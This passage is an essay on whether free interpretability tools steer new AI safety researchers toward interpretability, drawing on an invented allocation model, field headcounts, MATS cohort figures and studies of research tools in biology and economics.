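The marketing would mostly survive too, although tools make it easier to produce something worth showing. For example, Golden Gate Claude was a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified the matching feature. Nanda complains that few people excited by it asked whether a written instruction would have worked as well, though he suspects it wouldn't have worked quite as well. Anyone can now make a similar demonstration on Neuronpedia, so the tools add to the field's appeal as well as its convenience.

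It is harder to tell whether teaching material is a result of good tools or a separate reason newcomers choose a topic. People have to write the tutorials, and a few good teachers could do the same for another topic. But a coding exercise needs code that works on a student's machine, and a lesson on activation patching is much easier to write when a library handles the hooks. The 2026 ARENA course added lessons on attribution graphs about a year after Anthropic released software for drawing them. We would expect that order if tools lead to lessons, but a single case is weak evidence.

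The clearest effect of tools seems to be lower computing needs, mainly for work on dictionaries and circuits, since steering vectors and probes already needed little computing.

Nanda also said, more generally, that people in a young field "systematically favour research projects where they can get traction", because most attempts fail and any success is exciting. This comes closest to the claim that tools redirect researchers. If this is right, anything that makes quick success more likely will attract people, including a good library.

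Nanda is well placed to know what attracts newcomers because he has supervised about 50 junior researchers. But nearly all of them had already chosen interpretability, and he sees much less of the people who considered it and chose another topic. He also helped create several of the attractions he lists. His account makes it plausible that ease of entry matters, but doesn't show how much it matters compared with the appeal of the subject.

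He does say that a bias towards one field leads to "systematic bad resource allocation", but a list of reasons people join a field can't show where they ought to work. He also thinks that some people now in interpretability, possibly including himself, would otherwise not be doing safety work at all, so interpretability would not have drawn them away from other safety topics such as scalable oversight.

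### How strong could the pull be?

A small model shows how much speed alone could do. All the numbers in it are invented. A newcomer has 10 weeks and must choose between two topics. In Topic A, an attempt takes one week and succeeds 20% of the time, and each result adds 1 unit of safety. In Topic B, an attempt takes five weeks and succeeds 40% of the time, and each result adds 3 units. If the newcomer has time for $k$ attempts, each with probability $p$ of producing a result worth $v$, then

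$$P(\text{at least one result}) = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{expected value} = k \times p \times v$$

| | Attempts in 10 weeks | Chance of at least one result | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 10 | 89% | 2.0 |
| Topic B | 2 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Topic A with a new tool | 20 | 99% | 4.0 |

Without the tool, work on Topic B contributes 20% more to safety on average than work on Topic A. But 36% of newcomers to Topic B have no result after 10 weeks, compared with 11% in Topic A. Somebody who needs a result for an application has good reason to choose Topic A, even if they know that work on Topic B contributes more.

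The newcomer's chance of success depends heavily on the deadline. With four weeks, it is 59% in A and zero in B, because nobody can finish an attempt in B in that time. With 30 weeks, it is 99.9% in A and 95% in B, so choosing B adds very little risk. The length of a training programme can therefore affect which topic people choose, even if the tools stay the same.

If someone releases a tool that halves the time each attempt takes in Topic A, the newcomer can make 20 attempts in 10 weeks. This raises the chance of a result to 99% and the expected value to 4.0. Topic A is then the better choice by both standards, at least for the first person to arrive.

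Returns diminish as more people join, however. Suppose the $n$th researcher adds $4.0/n$ in Topic A and $2.4/n$ in Topic B, and that 40 newcomers are choosing. They do the most good when the last person to join each topic adds the same amount:

$$\frac{4.0}{a} = \frac{2.4}{b}, \quad a + b = 40 \quad \Rightarrow \quad a = 25, \; b = 15$$

At that split, the last person in each topic adds 0.16 units. If everyone instead chooses by the chance of getting a result, all 40 choose Topic A. The 40th person there adds 0.10 units, while the first person in Topic B would have added 2.4. The total is 17.1 units, compared with 23.2 at the best split, so about a quarter of the possible value is lost.

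Each of the 40 made the same choice independently, because each had the same deadline and the same need for a result. Crowding in the model therefore happens without fashion or imitation, so persuading newcomers to think for themselves would not prevent it. Giving them more time might, and so might rewarding good work on slow problems before it has produced a result.

The tool also made Topic A more valuable, so it would be right for some researchers to move there. Before the tool came out, the $n$th researcher in A added $2.0/n$, and the best split was 18 people in A and 22 in B. Afterwards, the best split was 25 in A and 15 in B. If seven people moved from B to A in response to the tool, their move would be justified and would not be a sign of crowding.

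With these numbers, the tool doesn't change the choice of anyone who goes only by the chance of a result. They would already have chosen Topic A, which offered an 89% chance against 64% for Topic B. The tool also reduces the misplacement, from 22 people too many in A to 15. It changes the choice only for people who were close to undecided. For example, a newcomer might prefer Topic B unless A is at least 30 percentage points more likely to give them a result. The tool widens the gap from 25 points to 35, so this person switches. We would need evidence about real newcomers to know how many are that close to switching.

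### What does the model leave out?

The model treats newcomers as interchangeable, but Nanda doubts that they are. He told 80,000 Hours that he would be much less effective in another field, partly because short feedback loops motivate him. Wiblin found it hard to believe that many 19- or 20-year-olds are strongly suited to interpretability but not to control or scalable oversight. Nanda conceded that he had no trial data and said he based his view on how much the best junior researchers differ from merely decent ones. If he is right, personal fit should decide many choices when another researcher would add about as much to either topic, since a person who is 50% better at one will usually do more good there. Fit matters much less when the last person in A adds 0.10 units and the first in B would add 2.4, because few people are 24 times better at one topic than at another.

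A failed attempt also has no value in the model. Nanda tells beginners that dropping a bad project after two weeks is a success if they learned from it, and he asks applicants for evidence against their hypotheses as well as for them. If other selectors also give credit for a well-analysed failure, Topic B is a safer choice than the 64% figure makes it look. The model also keeps the chance of a result in A the same however many people join. In a real topic the easy discoveries run out, and a reviewer who has seen ten similar projects may not be impressed by an eleventh. Newcomers would then see their own chances fall, and some would choose other topics without being told to.

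Newcomers need not stay with their first topic, either. Nanda thinks that people struggling to get into any part of AI safety might benefit from learning some interpretability, because it builds technical skills and is easy to start outside an established team. Cody Rushing, whom he supervised at MATS, now works full time on AI control at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. If many people follow that path, ten weeks in Topic A are partly training for Topic B, and counting first projects overstates how many researchers are misplaced. The first choice matters a great deal if most people stay where they started.

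Finally, all 40 newcomers in the model can enter whichever topic they like. Nanda points out that in practice, teams can grow only so fast and mentors can supervise only so many people. If Topic A had mentors for ten, the other thirty would face worse odds than 99%, and some might do better in Topic B even by their own standard. Mentors also supply much of the judgement about which problems are worth working on, so their own topics could influence newcomers as much as the software does.

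## Do the figures show researchers gathering where the tools are?

Counts of people and papers can show whether interpretability is larger than topics with weaker tools and whether its lead grew as the tools improved, but counts alone can't establish that the tools were the reason.

### How many people work on each topic?

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* catalogues work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The team collected over 3,000 links to papers and posts and sorted about 800 into research agendas. For most agendas, it also guessed how many people work on them, measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. Arb calls the review shallow because its members are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry.

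The project's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives these figures for nine of the agendas:

| Agenda | What it covers | Listed outputs | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | SAEs and similar dictionaries | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | Circuits inside models | 33 | 100–200 |
| Activation engineering | Steering | 15 | 20–100 |
| Control | Safeguards against uncooperative models | 22 | 5–50 |
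| Debate | Models arguing opposite sides | 6 | No estimate |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Weaker models supervising stronger ones | 4 | 2–20 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematics and philosophy of agency | 10 | No estimate |
| Capability evaluations | Tests of what models can do | 34 | 100+ |
| Red-teaming | Attacks on current models | 57 | 100+ |

Debate and agent foundations are the clearest cases of topics with weaker tools. A newcomer to SAEs can download the most expensive part of the work, but would have to do most of a debate experiment or a proof themselves. Sparse coding has about seven times as many listed outputs as debate, about four times as many as agent foundations, and twice as many as control, an experimental topic whose teaching material Nanda thought was less developed.

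Red-teaming has more listed outputs than any other agenda, including those in interpretability, and a researcher can do much of it with access only to a model's text. The website's agendas have 772 outputs in total, excluding the separate lists for each company. About 26% fall under "white-box safety", the site's heading for work on model internals, compared with 29% for black-box methods, 24% for evaluations and 8% for theory. These shares are approximate because some items appear under more than one agenda.

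The FTE figures are even less suitable for adding up. The white-box ranges sum to between 384 and 934 FTEs, and the upper figure exceeds a separate rough estimate of about 600 FTEs for all of technical AI safety in 2025. This is partly because of double counting. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) and *Other interpretability* name the same ten researchers and give the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. Definitions also differ. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of model behaviour that AI companies do after training, accounts for more than 500 FTEs, but many people would not count all of that as safety research.

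The underlying list also contains errors. After the review came out, a commenter from AE Studio pointed out that three entries for the company's work linked to real papers but gave them invented titles, apparently written by a language model. These errors hardly affect a count of outputs, but they show that the team checked some entries only lightly.

More seriously, counting papers favours topics where papers come quickly. Arb says it tried to include early-stage ideas but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. In the invented model from earlier, a newcomer to Topic A averages 2 results in ten weeks and a newcomer to Topic B averages 0.8. If equal numbers of people worked on each, A would still have 2.5 times as many results, and five times as many after the new tool. Much of the gap between sparse coding and debate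 could therefore come from the speed of the work rather than from which topic people chose.

Headcounts would avoid this problem, but Arb has none for debate or agent foundations. Comparing sparse coding with control is more useful because Arb estimates headcounts for both. Its highest guess for control equals its lowest guess for sparse coding, so if both ranges are about right, more people work on sparse coding.

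### What do newcomers choose?

Training programmes come closer to measuring newcomers' choices, although most publish little about them. MATS now runs three fellowships a year. Its *Summer 2026* lists interpretability, control, evaluations, governance and cybersecurity among the topics on offer but does not give the number of fellows working on each. Neither does the announcement for the autumn cohort (MATS, 2026).

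The figures for an older cohort are clearer. MATS's *Winter 2024* reports 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24. Interpretability made up 44% of the fellows' research, evaluations and demonstrations 18%, and oversight and control 17%. If each fellow worked on one topic, about 28 worked on interpretability and about 11 on each of the other two.

Released dictionaries can't explain much of this lead, because most of them did not exist yet. Google DeepMind, for example, did not publish Gemma Scope until the following July. TransformerLens had been available since 2022 and may well have contributed to the lead.

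MATS, one of the main routes into the field, then planned to give interpretability a smaller share of its places. In its retrospective on that winter, it said it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". It aimed for 35% interpretability and 27% oversight and control in summer 2024, the same summer that the largest set of free dictionaries came out. The organisers chose these targets, so they are weak evidence of what newcomers wanted. Individual mentors also affect the split a good deal, since one of them supervised 10 of the 63 fellows that winter.

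Applications are better evidence of what attracts people, because applicants can state an interest whether or not a mentor has room for them. The summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes drew 1,331 applicants, and interpretability was the most popular topic among both applicants and prospective mentors. But people who like interpretability may be especially likely to apply to a programme known for its interpretability mentors. Applicants' answers to the same question about their interests, from every cohort since 2022, would show whether interest rose after particular releases.

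### Has interpretability grown faster than other topics?

The number of papers that use the term "mechanistic interpretability" has grown quickly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a database search for the phrase returned 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers across three publication venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and suggests the total could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. The two works searched different collections, so their numbers can't be read as a single series. Both growth rates are far above the 20% a year that Arb estimates for AI safety as a whole.

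Workshop attendance also suggests wide interest. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop on the topic, reports that the second, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, drew over 600 people. Attending takes less commitment than submitting a paper, so this figure probably includes many people who work on something else.

Some of the growth in papers comes from a change of name. Barez and colleagues describe research communities that studied neural networks separately before gradually coming together under the term "mechanistic interpretability". A researcher who trained probes on a language model in 2018 would probably have called the work natural language processing, but today it might count towards the 100 papers.

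A broader category avoids some of this problem, and it gives a very different result. *Whose Safety?* (2026) divides safety papers into groups and follows each group's share over time:

| Group | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |

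On these figures, interpretability's share of safety papers fell during the years in which its tools improved most. The number of interpretability papers probably still rose, since total safety papers only had to grow 1.7-fold to make up for the smaller share. The total would have had to grow 29-fold to keep the number of agent foundations papers from falling.

The 2020 baseline is uncertain, however. *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and the 2020 percentages would fit a sample of only 34, with 19 papers on interpretability and 6 on agent foundations. A few more or fewer papers on a topic would change its 2020 share considerably, so the direction of the large changes is more believable than their exact size.

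The big gains in share went to work on attacking and constraining models. *Whose Safety?* connects these gains with the spread of chatbots. If tools alone decided where researchers went, interpretability should have gained share too. Agent foundations fits the claim about tools better, because it has no quick experiments and nearly disappeared. But a count of conference papers can miss much of that work, which appears on internet forums. Arb includes forum posts, and agent foundations still makes up only about 1.3% of its listed outputs.

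*Unboxing the Black Box*, however, says that interest in mechanistic interpretability remains limited compared with other research on explaining AI, because taking a complex model apart requires so much expertise and effort. First experiments may still be cheap, but this suggests that they have not yet made the topic large by the standards of AI research as a whole.

Another way to measure the tools' influence would be to count the papers that cite TransformerLens, SAELens, Gemma Scope or Neuronpedia. This would show how much the tools are used, but not whether they drew researchers to the topic. Someone who was going to study SAEs anyway will use and cite a dictionary once one is released.

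*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, May 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It studies how further training changes Gemma 3 1B, using nine dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2 and feature descriptions from Neuronpedia. After training on four separate tasks, the model's activations pointed in nearly the same direction as before, with a similarity of at least 0.96 out of 1. When Chopra rewrote the activations as combinations of dictionary features, the similarity fell as low as 0.56, though part of that fall may come from the dictionaries, which can fit a model less well after further training. The tools clearly made this project easier, because Chopra is an independent researcher, for whom training nine dictionaries first would have been a considerable obstacle. But we can't tell from the paper whether, without them, Chopra would have worked on scalable oversight, done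 a different interpretability project, or not done safety research at all.

### Which models do interpretability researchers study?

Tools might also influence which models interpretability researchers study. There seems to be no published count of how much of their work uses GPT-2 Small, Pythia or Gemma 2, but *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) provides one for a neighbouring topic, research on syntax in language models. Google's BERT, from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The review attributes this partly to BERT's early availability, but also to its good performance and its suitability for many questions.

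BERT's lead also faded. Interest in the topic peaked in 2022, and in later years most work moved to models that write text from left to right, as GPT-2 does. If interpretability follows the same pattern, the models its researchers now favour will lose their lead, though perhaps years after better models become available.

Researchers still study GPT-2 Small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines how the model handles sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A well-known 2023 conference paper studied the same model on the same task. This is only one example, but it shows why researchers come back to an old model. They can test a new method on a case that others have already examined in detail. With a new model, they would be unsure whether a surprising result came from the method or the model.

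Benchmarks can reinforce such habits. *MIB* (2025), which compares interpretability methods on shared tasks, uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models were chosen to cover a range of sizes, families and abilities, and also for their prominence in the field. Neuronpedia lists released dictionaries for all of them except the Qwen model. Anyone who wants to compare a new method with those in the benchmark now has a reason to use the same models.

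*MIB* warns that GPT-2 Small may work in a qualitatively different way from larger models trained on more data. A finding about how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence may not apply to a model that plans a long task or recognises that it is being tested. Those behaviours matter more for safety, and GPT-2 Small can't do either well enough to study.

Even a varied set of popular models would not be a representative sample of possible models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that developers release models for their own research or commercial reasons. Most developers also publish only one finished version of each model, so a researcher who finds a circuit in it can't tell whether the same training, started from different random numbers, would have produced that circuit again. Pythia is a useful exception because EleutherAI released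 several versions of it, including some from partway through training.

Researchers outside interpretability also rely on open models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that Llama models are the most used across research on large general-purpose models. So an open model can attract a lot of research even from people who have no interest in its internals.

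### Did the tools come before the interest?

Interest in model internals is much older than the tools. Barez and colleagues trace modern work on them to 2014, when researchers visualised what an image model's filters had learned. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and Chris Olah and colleagues began researching circuits in 2020. Nanda was already doing this kind of research when he wrote TransformerLens, which came out in 2022.

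SAEs followed a similar order. Anthropic published influential SAE results in October 2023. Bloom released his GPT-2 Small dictionaries in 2024, and Gemma Scope followed that July. Researchers who started working on SAEs in 2024 may have come because of the dictionaries. They may just as well have come because of Anthropic's paper and found the dictionaries useful after they started.

The people who build the tools also often come from the field the tools are supposed to have enlarged. MATS reports that Bloom, who maintained TransformerLens and wrote SAELens, was one of Nanda's fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort, and that a fellow from the following summer co-founded Decode Research. A programme with many interpretability fellows thus helped produce the people who made interpretability easier for later newcomers, so in this case the field's growth led to tools, even if the tools then led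 to more growth.

Several other causes changed over the same period:

- **Money.** Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Anthropic among its supporters, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety names the Long-Term Future Fund and leading AI companies as funders of work on SAEs. A funder who becomes enthusiastic about interpretability can pay for software and salaries at the same time.
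- **Mentors.** Nanda says that in three years he supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 top conference papers. His influence as a mentor is very hard to separate from the influence of TransformerLens and Gemma Scope, which he also helped to create.
- **Demand.** *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* attributes the topic's growth to the use of language models in medicine, law and national security, where people need to know why a model gave a particular answer.

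The fascination that Nanda described would also have had an effect. We'd expect the number of interpretability papers to rise after each release if tools attracted researchers, but also if any of these other causes did.

### How could a study separate the causes?

A better test would use the fact that some open models have released dictionaries and others don't. General enthusiasm for interpretability should raise the number of papers on all similar models, whereas the effect of a dictionary should appear mainly on the model it was made for. Suppose $G$ is the number of interpretability papers per month on a model that gains dictionaries, and $C$ is the number on a similar model that doesn't. The estimate is then

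$$\text{effect} = (G_{\text{after}} - G_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

If papers on the first model rose from 4 to 10 a month while papers on the second rose from 5 to 7, the estimated effect would be 4 papers a month. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that the two models would have gained the same number of papers if nobody had released the dictionaries.

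Gemma 2 2B is a poor choice for this test because Google released it on 31 July 2024, the same day as Gemma Scope, so there is no earlier period to compare against. The 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions had come out five weeks earlier, but that is still too little time for most researchers to finish a paper.

Gemma 3 is a much better case. Google released four sizes on 12 March 2025, just over nine months before Gemma Scope 2 came out on 19 December. (A fifth size, with 270 million parameters, arrived in August, so its "before" period is shorter.) Google DeepMind also had its own reasons to make dictionaries for Google's models, so its choice depended less on which models outsiders already liked. Bloom's GPT-2 Small dictionaries lack this advantage because that model was already a favourite.

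Papers on Gemma 3 from early 2026 would mostly describe projects that began before the dictionaries came out. Chopra's appeared about five months after them. The study would have to allow for a delay of several months, and by then researchers might be leaving Gemma 3 for newer models. It would also need comparison models of a similar age and size that have no dictionaries. These are becoming scarce, because Neuronpedia now lists dictionaries for several generations of Qwen, as well as for Llama, OLMo and OpenAI's open models. Someone would have to find out when each set was released and check for smaller releases elsewhere.

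A more fundamental problem is that a dictionary may draw researchers from one model to another without bringing anyone new into interpretability. In the example, both models might have gained 4 papers a month without the dictionaries, reaching 8 and 9. If the researchers behind 2 of those papers then switched to the model with dictionaries, the counts would be the observed 10 and 7. The formula would still give an effect of 4 papers a month, even though the total is 17 either way and the dictionaries have added nothing to interpretability as a whole.

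A study could reduce this problem by tracking authors as well as papers, to see whether more people published their first safety paper on interpretability after the release and fewer began with control, oversight or theory. MATS applications would be even more useful because they record what people hoped to work on before a mentor accepted or rejected them. Neither source would rule out the other causes entirely, but a sudden change within months of a release would be hard to attribute to fascination, which presumably changes more slowly.

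No published study appears to have made this comparison for interpretability tools. The closest is probably *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), which uses the same design to study Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023. It compares language-model researchers' activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with a comparison group's before and after the release, excluding Meta employees. Contributions dipped in the week of the release, then rose and levelled off some weeks later. The overall increase was statistically significant for both university and company researchers.

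This supports the idea that an open release can make researchers more active. But *Open Sourcing GPTs* treats code contributions as only a rough measure of research and does not claim to have found the exact size of LLaMA's effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 within weeks of LLaMA, which could also have made language-model researchers more active than everyone else. The study also followed people who already worked on language models, so it measured how active they were, not whether anyone changed topic.

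## What have other sciences learned about tools and the choice of topic?

Biologists and economists have compared similar research topics with and without a new tool, in studies of proteins, satellite images, laboratory mice and a games controller. In some cases researchers concentrated on whatever the tools covered, while in others cheaper access brought in new people with new questions. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for AI safety topics.

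### Proteins with and without good tools

Humans have 48 nuclear receptors, which are proteins that control genes in response to hormones and similar molecules. Biologists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did or which molecules bound to them. Drug companies considered the whole family promising, so they tried to make a chemical probe for every receptor. A probe is a molecule that activates or blocks a receptor so that biologists can see what changes in the cell. The companies succeeded with only some of the receptors.

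Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, counted the papers on each of 48 receptors. In 2009, the 19 most studied receptors all had a high-quality probe that anyone could buy, compared with only 2 of the other 29. Eight of the newer receptors had become major topics since 1995, and the only common factor the researchers knew of was a good probe on the market. Many of the neglected receptors had probes too, but these worked poorly in cells or were not for sale.

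A receptor's share of the papers also tended to rise when its probe came out. Before the probes existed, the newer receptors that attracted interest fastest were mostly those with genetic links to disease. Disease links also seem to guide research on ion channels, a family of proteins with few selective probes. So biologists do respond to signs of importance, but Isserlin and colleagues think tools had more influence on receptor research in the long run.

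They also say they can't separate causation from correlation. The companies tried every receptor, so the probes don't simply reflect what toolmakers already liked. But the companies' successes weren't random, because a receptor that binds small molecules easily is easier to make a probe for and may also be a better drug target, which would attract researchers anyway.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across human genes. They tried to predict how many papers had been written about each of about 13,000 genes, using 430 physical, chemical and biological properties such as the gene's length and how much of its protein cells make. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the number of papers on the matching genes in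 mice, flies and other laboratory organisms raised the correlation to 0.87. Scientists had already suspected that the 15 most informative properties affected how easy a gene was to study with older methods.

The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, but they received about 13 times as much attention. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Even grants for exploratory research, which don't require preliminary data, mostly followed the existing imbalance.

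These are predictions, so they can't show whether scientists chose genes because they were easy to study or kept working on them out of habit. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) supports habit. It compares well-studied and neglected genes active mainly in the brain, finds no prominent differences between the two groups, and suggests that early discovery and research momentum explain most of the gap in attention. If so, a topic that gets good tools early might keep attracting more research long after other topics have equally good tools.

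### How can a useful discovery make a group worse off?

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect can arise even when everyone is rational and the information is accurate.

In their model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two periods. At the end of the first period, everyone sees the results of the projects people tried, and in the second period anyone can switch to the best one. People who copy a project earn as much as the person who found it. In one of the paper's examples, five people choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6, and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average.

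Without any information, the five people each try a different project and earn 3.6 on average in the first period. They then switch to the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, for a total of 14.6 each.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Anyone who tries something else gives up 2.4 straight away, and has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second period:

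$$6 - 3.6 = 2.4 \quad > \quad 0.2 \times (15 - 6) = 1.8$$

No individual gains by exploring, so all five choose the known project twice and earn 12 each. If one person took the known project and the other four explored the rest, the five would average 15.4, more than they earned without the information. But each of those four would do better by leaving the exploring to someone else.

The paper models information about a project's value, whereas a software library reduces the work a project takes. A small change to the example shows that a tool can have the same effect. Suppose the known project is worth 5, and the others are worth 0, 5 or 15 with the same probabilities as before. On average, the first person to explore gives up 1.5 in the first period and gains 2 in the second, so exploring is worthwhile. It is also worthwhile for a second person, but not for a third. Group members average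 13.0 each over the two periods.

Then somebody releases a free tool that makes the known project worth 6 to everyone who uses it. Exploring now means giving up 2.5 to gain 1.8, so nobody does it. All five earn 12, and the group is worse off even though the tool works as promised. If the tool had raised the project's value to 7, everyone would have earned 14, and the group would have been better off than without the tool, even with nobody exploring. So a tool that stops people exploring can still do more good than harm if it sufficiently improves the work it makes easier.

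Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the original model in an online experiment with 180 people. Groups of five searched for gems in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of containing a topaz (the least valuable gem), a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond (the most valuable). In some rounds, the players saw the contents of one mountain before they started.

| Shown at the start | Unknown mountains explored | Found a diamond, if there was one | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
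|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Groups that saw a ruby earned more in the first period than groups that saw nothing, but their loss in the second period was larger than that gain. A newcomer on a ten-week programme might benefit early from a safe topic and move on before the loss appears. More risk-averse players were also less likely to explore, and newcomers living on their savings have good reason to avoid risk.

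The effect depended on how much copying paid. When only the first three people to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, showing a ruby reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points instead of 39. When only the first person could earn anything, showing a ruby made no difference.

Hoelzemann and colleagues looked at the search for genes that cause diseases to see whether scientists behave the same way. In one of their examples, a 1982 study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers followed up that link and didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

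Across several thousand diseases, those with a middling lead by 2000 were less likely to get a strong lead later than those with only weak leads. The difference is 10.5 percentage points in the paper's main table but 16 points in its abstract. The effect was larger for diseases that few scientists studied, and there was no clear effect for diseases that many studied.

A middling early lead might also be a sign that a disease has no strong gene to find. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used human genes that have a counterpart in mice, which makes them cheaper to study. Scientists published on these genes 2.6 years earlier on average. In some diseases, many of these convenient genes are middling, so researchers are more likely to come across a middling lead early. Using this variation gives a much larger estimate, a 60-point reduction. However, the comparison group now includes diseases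 whose strong gene was already known by 2000, which makes the gap larger. Diseases with many convenient middling genes might also have fewer strong genes to find. The study is therefore better evidence that middling leads slow the search than of the size of the effect.

### Do AI methods narrow the natural sciences?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a much more general tool, AI, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI methods, and it found about 311,000 among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

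However, the AI papers covered a slightly narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how far samples of AI papers and other papers spread. The AI papers spread 4.63% less. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often, which suggests that many people were building on the same popular result but not on each other's work. Scientists tended to use AI on subjects with plenty of data, while a subject's funding priority was almost unrelated to how much they used it.

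This comparison of two sets of papers doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. If scientists produced the AI papers in addition to all the work they would otherwise have done, science could cover more topics even though the AI papers are closer together in subject. Papers that use AI also share vocabulary such as "neural network", which could make their subjects look more alike than they are. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. The personal rewards they found would give scientists a reason to use AI regardless of its effect on the range of topics.

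### When did cheaper access widen research?

Landsat is a series of satellites that has photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 a private operator charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing them. The US government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) estimate in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* that a typical study needed at least six images. Six images cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 afterwards, or less if the researchers could borrow some.

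Papers using Landsat became much more common after 1995, but growing interest in the environment might explain the increase. To separate that from the effect of cheaper access, Nagaraj and colleagues divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with few usable images, so cheaper access should matter less there. The researchers compared the growth in papers on these blocks with the growth on blocks with many good images. By this comparison, better access tripled the number of papers per block and raised the number of highly cited papers sixfold.

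Much of the growth came from scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries. Papers by people who had not used Landsat before 1995 covered 3,982 places that no Landsat paper had studied, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one established user. Newcomers published more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to introduce a new place. They also brought new subjects, such as the use of satellite images to study how freshwater snails spread disease in China's Sichuan province.

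The evidence on variety is weaker than the evidence on quantity, because these counts of places and subjects don't use the comparison between blocks. That comparison also shows a streetlight effect, in that research after 1995 grew most in places the satellites happened to have photographed well. Cheap images let researchers study more of the world, but cloudy places benefited less.

In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) compared changes in research on these mice with changes in research on engineered mice that the agreements didn't cover. Easier access brought in new researchers and led to more varied research. It didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice, as it might have if giving tools away discouraged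 people from making them.

Programmers unexpectedly hacked Microsoft's Kinect, a games controller that senses players' movements, which suddenly gave researchers cheap motion-sensing equipment. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) uses this as a natural experiment. Microsoft made the device for games, so its arrival is unlikely to reflect growing scientific interest in motion sensing. Researchers already in the area took up a wider range of topics, and the range widened more among newcomers.

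### What separates the two groups?

One possible explanation is that general access to a whole domain widens research, while detailed information about a few objects narrows it. The cases fit this only partly:

| Study | What became cheap or available | How much it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isserlin and colleagues | Chemical probes | Some receptors | Research favoured those receptors |
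| Hoelzemann and colleagues | The value of a middling project | One project | People explored less |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Satellite images | Most of the Earth | More places and subjects |
| Isserlin and colleagues | The human genome sequence | Every gene | Research priorities changed little |
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods | Any subject with enough data | Slightly narrower set of papers |
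| Aghion and colleagues | Engineered mice | Certain mice | More varied research |
| Furman and Teodoridis | A motion sensor | One device with many uses | More varied research |

The first three rows fit. The genome sequence is the clearest exception. It gave everyone a list of all human genes but did little to spread research among them. In the kinase family of 518 proteins, for example, the 50 most studied accounted for 84% of the family's papers up to 2002, and the same 50 still accounted for 74% in 2009. The 300 least studied received 5%.

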